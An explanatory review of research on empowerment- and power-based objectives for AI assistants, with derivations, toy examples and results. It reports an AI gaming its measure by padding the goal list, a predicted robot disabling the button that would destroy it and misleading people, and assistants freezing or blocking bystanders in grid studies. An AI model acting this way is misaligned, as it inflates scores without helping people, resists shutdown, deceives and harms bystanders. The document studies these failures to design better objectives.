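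### From empowerment down to success

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig work out how a person's empowerment relates to their success in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. The person has one of N goals, which the robot doesn't know, and acts for T steps while watching what happens. The robot's behaviour is fixed and counts as part of the environment. Four quantities then stand in order:

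B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

E(s) is the person's empowerment over the whole trajectory ξ. I(A → ξ | s) is the information the person's actual actions generate, I(G; ξ | s) is goal revelation, and B(s) is a floor that depends on how often the person would attain each goal.

The inequality on the right follows from the definition of empowerment as a maximum over every way of acting, since the person's actual behaviour is one of those ways. The quantity that empowerment maximises is called directed information:

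I(A → ξ | s) = Σ_t I(A₁,…,A_t ; S_t | S₀,…,S_{t−1})

Each term measures how many bits of information the actions so far add about the next state, beyond what the earlier states provide. Ordinary mutual information would also count a person's reactions to events they can't influence, such as the weather.

The middle inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through what the person does. Once we know the states and actions so far, the goal adds nothing about the next state. Applying the chain rule at every step and adding up gives

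I(A → ξ | s) = I(G; ξ | s) + I(A → ξ | G, s)

The last term can't be negative. It measures influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as the effects of trying doors at random. The simpler data-processing inequality doesn't apply here because the person reacts to what they see. Suppose a coin falls at random and the person then announces whether it shows the side they had in mind. You can't infer their goal from the coin alone, but you can from the coin and the announcement together. So the goal and the world can still be dependent once the actions are known, while the inequality requires them to be independent.

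For the left inequality, suppose that no trajectory satisfies two goals and that every goal is equally likely. An observer can then guess the goal by checking which one the trajectory satisfied, and will be right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality turns the error rate e into a limit on the remaining uncertainty, which gives

I(G; ξ | s) ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. With sixteen goals and 90% success, the floor is about 3.1 bits, the same value that Modirshanechi and colleagues derived for a goal-conditioned agent.

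Claude derived this chain and the satisfaction floor, and every step is correct under the stated assumptions. High success guarantees that all the other quantities are high, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee this for the quantities below it in the chain.

### Seven switches and four locked doors

Suppose a person stands in a hall with four rooms leading off it, and their goal is to enter one of them. The hall also has a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. In each of three steps, the person can head for a room, flip a switch or wait. The robot can either lock the doors and connect the board, or open the doors and disconnect the board.

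With the board connected, each step has eight distinguishable results (seven flips or no change). Three steps give 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the doors open, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall. That makes 13 trajectories, or about 3.70 bits.

| Measure | Board works, doors locked | Doors open, board dead |
|---|---|---|
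| Empowerment over the whole trajectory | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment over the final state | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Empowerment over the person's final location | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Success at the person's goal | 0% | 100% |

The second and third rows go beyond the case in the paper but follow from the same set-up. After three steps the board can be in any of 64 patterns, and a person with open doors can be in any of five places. Counting only final states therefore doesn't change which setting scores highest.

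A robot that maximises the person's empowerment locks the doors, and the gap between the two options widens with the number of steps. With ten steps, the board gives 30 bits and the open doors give 5.4. If empowerment is measured over the person's location instead, the robot leaves the doors open. This is goal-space empowerment applied to a person, and it works because someone has already decided that locations matter and switches don't.

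### Crossed wires

Another problem can arise even when the features are well chosen. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals, and an interface achieves it 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the interface fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. An observer learns the goal when the interface works and learns nothing about it when the interface fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

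Now suppose someone crosses the wires, so that each request produces what the other one should have. The observer still learns the goal 90% of the time, because a trajectory that delivers one outcome always means the person wanted the other. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, while success falls from 90% to zero. The floor from goal attainment falls from 0.53 bits to zero. (The satisfaction floor, computed from usage logs, actually rises from 0.65 bits to 0.86, so anyone monitoring it must also check whether people succeed more often than chance.)

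Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no quantity unchanged by such relabelling can guarantee any success. This is not a problem for an agent learning its own skills, because its skill codes have no meaning until training gives them one. But a person's goals have meanings from the start, so an assistant's reward needs something that pairs each goal with the right outcome, as the decoder does in ordinary goal-reaching training.

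### How often the measures agree

Both cases are designed to make the measures differ, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared them in random worlds. Each of 50,000 states was a random table of probabilities linking eight actions to five outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. The person took one action, the one most likely to produce the outcome they wanted. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The chain of inequalities held in every state.

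The states were grouped into 1,000 worlds of 50 states each. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the worlds, while goal revelation and the floor agreed in 41.8%. A random pick from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so the paper's comparison with a coin flip sets the chance level too high. Disagreements were mild, as the state with the most goal revelation ranked on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Agreement weakened as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

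The paper cautions that these worlds favour agreement. Every outcome is a goal, so there is no equivalent of the useless switches, and there are no crossed wires either. The results therefore describe worlds where the designer already has the right features and a working interface.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build a measure from success itself. They start from a family of goals a person might have, each of them a set of acceptable states. The capability C(s,g) is the discounted chance that the person would attain goal g from state s if they pursued it:

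C(s,g) = 1 if s already satisfies g, and otherwise γ times the average of C(s′,g) over the next state s′

It is zero if the attempt ends without success. The average depends on a model of how the person would act with that goal, mistakes included. The person's power is then

power(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s,g)^ζ

with ζ greater than 1. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain, without delay, has log₂ k bits. This resembles the power of Turner and colleagues, but it is the person's power, and it adds up chances of success instead of averaging rewards.

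The formula comes largely from conditions that Heitzig and Potham think any such measure should meet. All goals in the family must count equally. Power must rise whenever any capability rises, and adding an unreachable goal must not change it. Delaying everything equally must not change which state ranks higher, and power over two unconnected situations must equal the sum of the power over each. The last main condition favors reliable success, by requiring that power increase when some chance of success shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one.

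That last condition requires ζ to be greater than 1. With ζ = 1, a person who can attain two goals for certain and a person who has a 50% chance at each of four both have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham recommend, the first person still has 1 bit but the second has none.

In the hall with four rooms, if the family contains the four rooms and "stay in the hall", and there is no discounting, then power and empowerment over the person's location are both 0 bits with the doors locked and 2.32 bits with them open. If the robot opens the doors but mixes up the signs, so that each door leads to the wrong room, this empowerment stays at 2.32 bits but power drops to 0.

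Because the measure takes mistakes into account, it also discourages a robot from offering too many options. Suppose a person is about 7.4 times as likely to choose the option they want as any other single option. With 6 options they choose correctly 60% of the time, which gives 1.09 bits of power at ζ = 2. With 20 options they choose correctly only 28% of the time, and power falls to 0.65 bits. By contrast, an assistant that maximises empowerment would keep adding options.

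The measure also rewards asking for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person presses the wrong button 10% of the time and the discount is 0.99 per step. If the robot obeys at once, the discounted chance of success is 0.89. If it asks once for confirmation and starts again when the answers conflict, the chance rises to 0.96. Asking twice does slightly worse than asking once.

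Some predicted behaviour is less welcome. In a simplified model, the robot usually leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might mislead people about one another when correct beliefs would make their goals harder to attain. These predictions come from small models, and Heitzig and Potham leave tests at scale to later work. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) had earlier proposed ways to compute or approximate the measure from a model of the world.

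### Who writes the list of goals?

The weak point is the family of goals, which Heitzig and Potham acknowledge can be misspecified or manipulated, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. They also warn of "wishful thinking", in which convenient but inaccurate models and goal sets make people look more powerful than they are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot that maximises this kind of power can game the choice of family.

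A robot that has any say in the list of goals can raise a person's measured power without helping them. Suppose the person can attain only one goal in the family, that the wall stays white, so their power is 0 bits. If the robot adds 1,023 slightly different descriptions of a white wall, each already satisfied, the person's power rises to 10 bits although nothing in the world has changed. A designer can accidentally distort the measure in the same way by listing each of 32 lamp patterns as a goal beside only four positions for the box.

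Heitzig and Potham consider one remedy, which is to remove the choice of goals, for example by making every possible state a goal. Nobody can then pad the list, but the useless switches count again because the list no longer carries information about what matters to the person. In the hall, a person could attain 64 such goals (6 bits) with the board connected and five (2.32 bits) with the doors open. Power defined this way favours the locked doors, just as full-state empowerment does.

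### The case for leaving goals out

Researchers who prefer goal-free measures made their case before these counterexamples appeared, but their arguments partly rebut them. Du and colleagues found that when neither candidate goal on the list was the true one, success from the centre of the grid dropped to 55%. Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't guess which goal a person has, so it wouldn't fail in quite this way, but it would have no reason to protect a goal missing from its list. It also needs a model of how the person would pursue every goal on the list. Myers and colleagues' method needs only a person who takes actions and an environment that responds.

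The useless switches are also less of a problem for effective empowerment than for the maximum. If the person keeps trying the locked doors, their actions have no effect and their effective empowerment is zero. With the doors open, it is 2 bits at the first step. An assistant trained on Myers and colleagues' measure would therefore open the doors, as long as the person keeps trying them. If the person got bored and started flipping switches, the assistant would be rewarded for that too. Du and colleagues' substitute, which uses random continuations, would count the switches from the start if its features included them.

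Crossed wires remain a problem for both, because mutual information can't detect them. How much this matters depends on how quickly people adapt. A person who notices that two buttons have swapped can press the other one and return to 90% success. In a familiar interface, this may take only a few attempts. But if the consequences are slow, rare or irreversible, the person may never get the chance to learn.

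Both groups suggest combining the approaches. Du and colleagues propose a hybrid because their assistant could have moved the block off the goal in the cases where goal inference got stuck. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by its current probability and updating the weights as the robot learns about the person. Such a robot would start by treating all the listed goals alike and could end up serving only one. The designer would also have to choose how fast it learns and forgets.

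### The people nobody asked

An assistant that increases one person's control can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on five-by-five grids. The user and bystander each walked towards goals that reappeared elsewhere when reached, and the assistant could move the boxes in their way. The researchers trained the assistant to serve the user, then measured how much the bystander's actions affected the state three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this effect was smaller than with an assistant that acted at random.

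The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which that happened.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two kinds of training was statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it can eliminate by freezing the bystander. The other assistant assumes the bystander moves randomly when it estimates the user's empowerment, so it gains less from freezing the bystander.

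The rates depend heavily on the comparison with a random assistant. The paper counts any reduction in a bystander's control, however small, so an assistant that affected bystanders purely by chance would score around 50%. Most of the rates are near or below that figure, and they don't measure how much control bystanders lost. The random assistant is also an unusual baseline. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves it there because the user never needs that cell. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, even though the trained one didn't reduce the bystander's control.

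In other cases, the assistant's actions more clearly reduced the bystander's options. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the attempt. Another froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where serving the user alone had disempowered the bystander, the joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less.

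A sum still allows one person's gain to pay for another's loss. Suppose the user has 3 bits and the bystander 1, and the assistant could raise the user to 5 by taking away the bystander's last bit. The sum rises from 4 to 5, so the assistant does it. Heitzig and Potham combine people differently:

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · power_h)

where h runs over everyone affected and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, the same trade lowers P from 0.68 to −0.04, so the assistant refuses. With ξ = 2, no gain to three other people who have 1 bit each can make up for taking someone's last bit.

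This protection covers only what the measure counts for each person. Yang and colleagues measure bystanders' influence over the whole state, so a bystander could gain influence over boxes they don't care about while losing access to the one cell they need. With Heitzig and Potham's measure, the assistant would need a family of goals and a model of behaviour for every bystander as well as for the user, and it usually knows much less about the bystanders.
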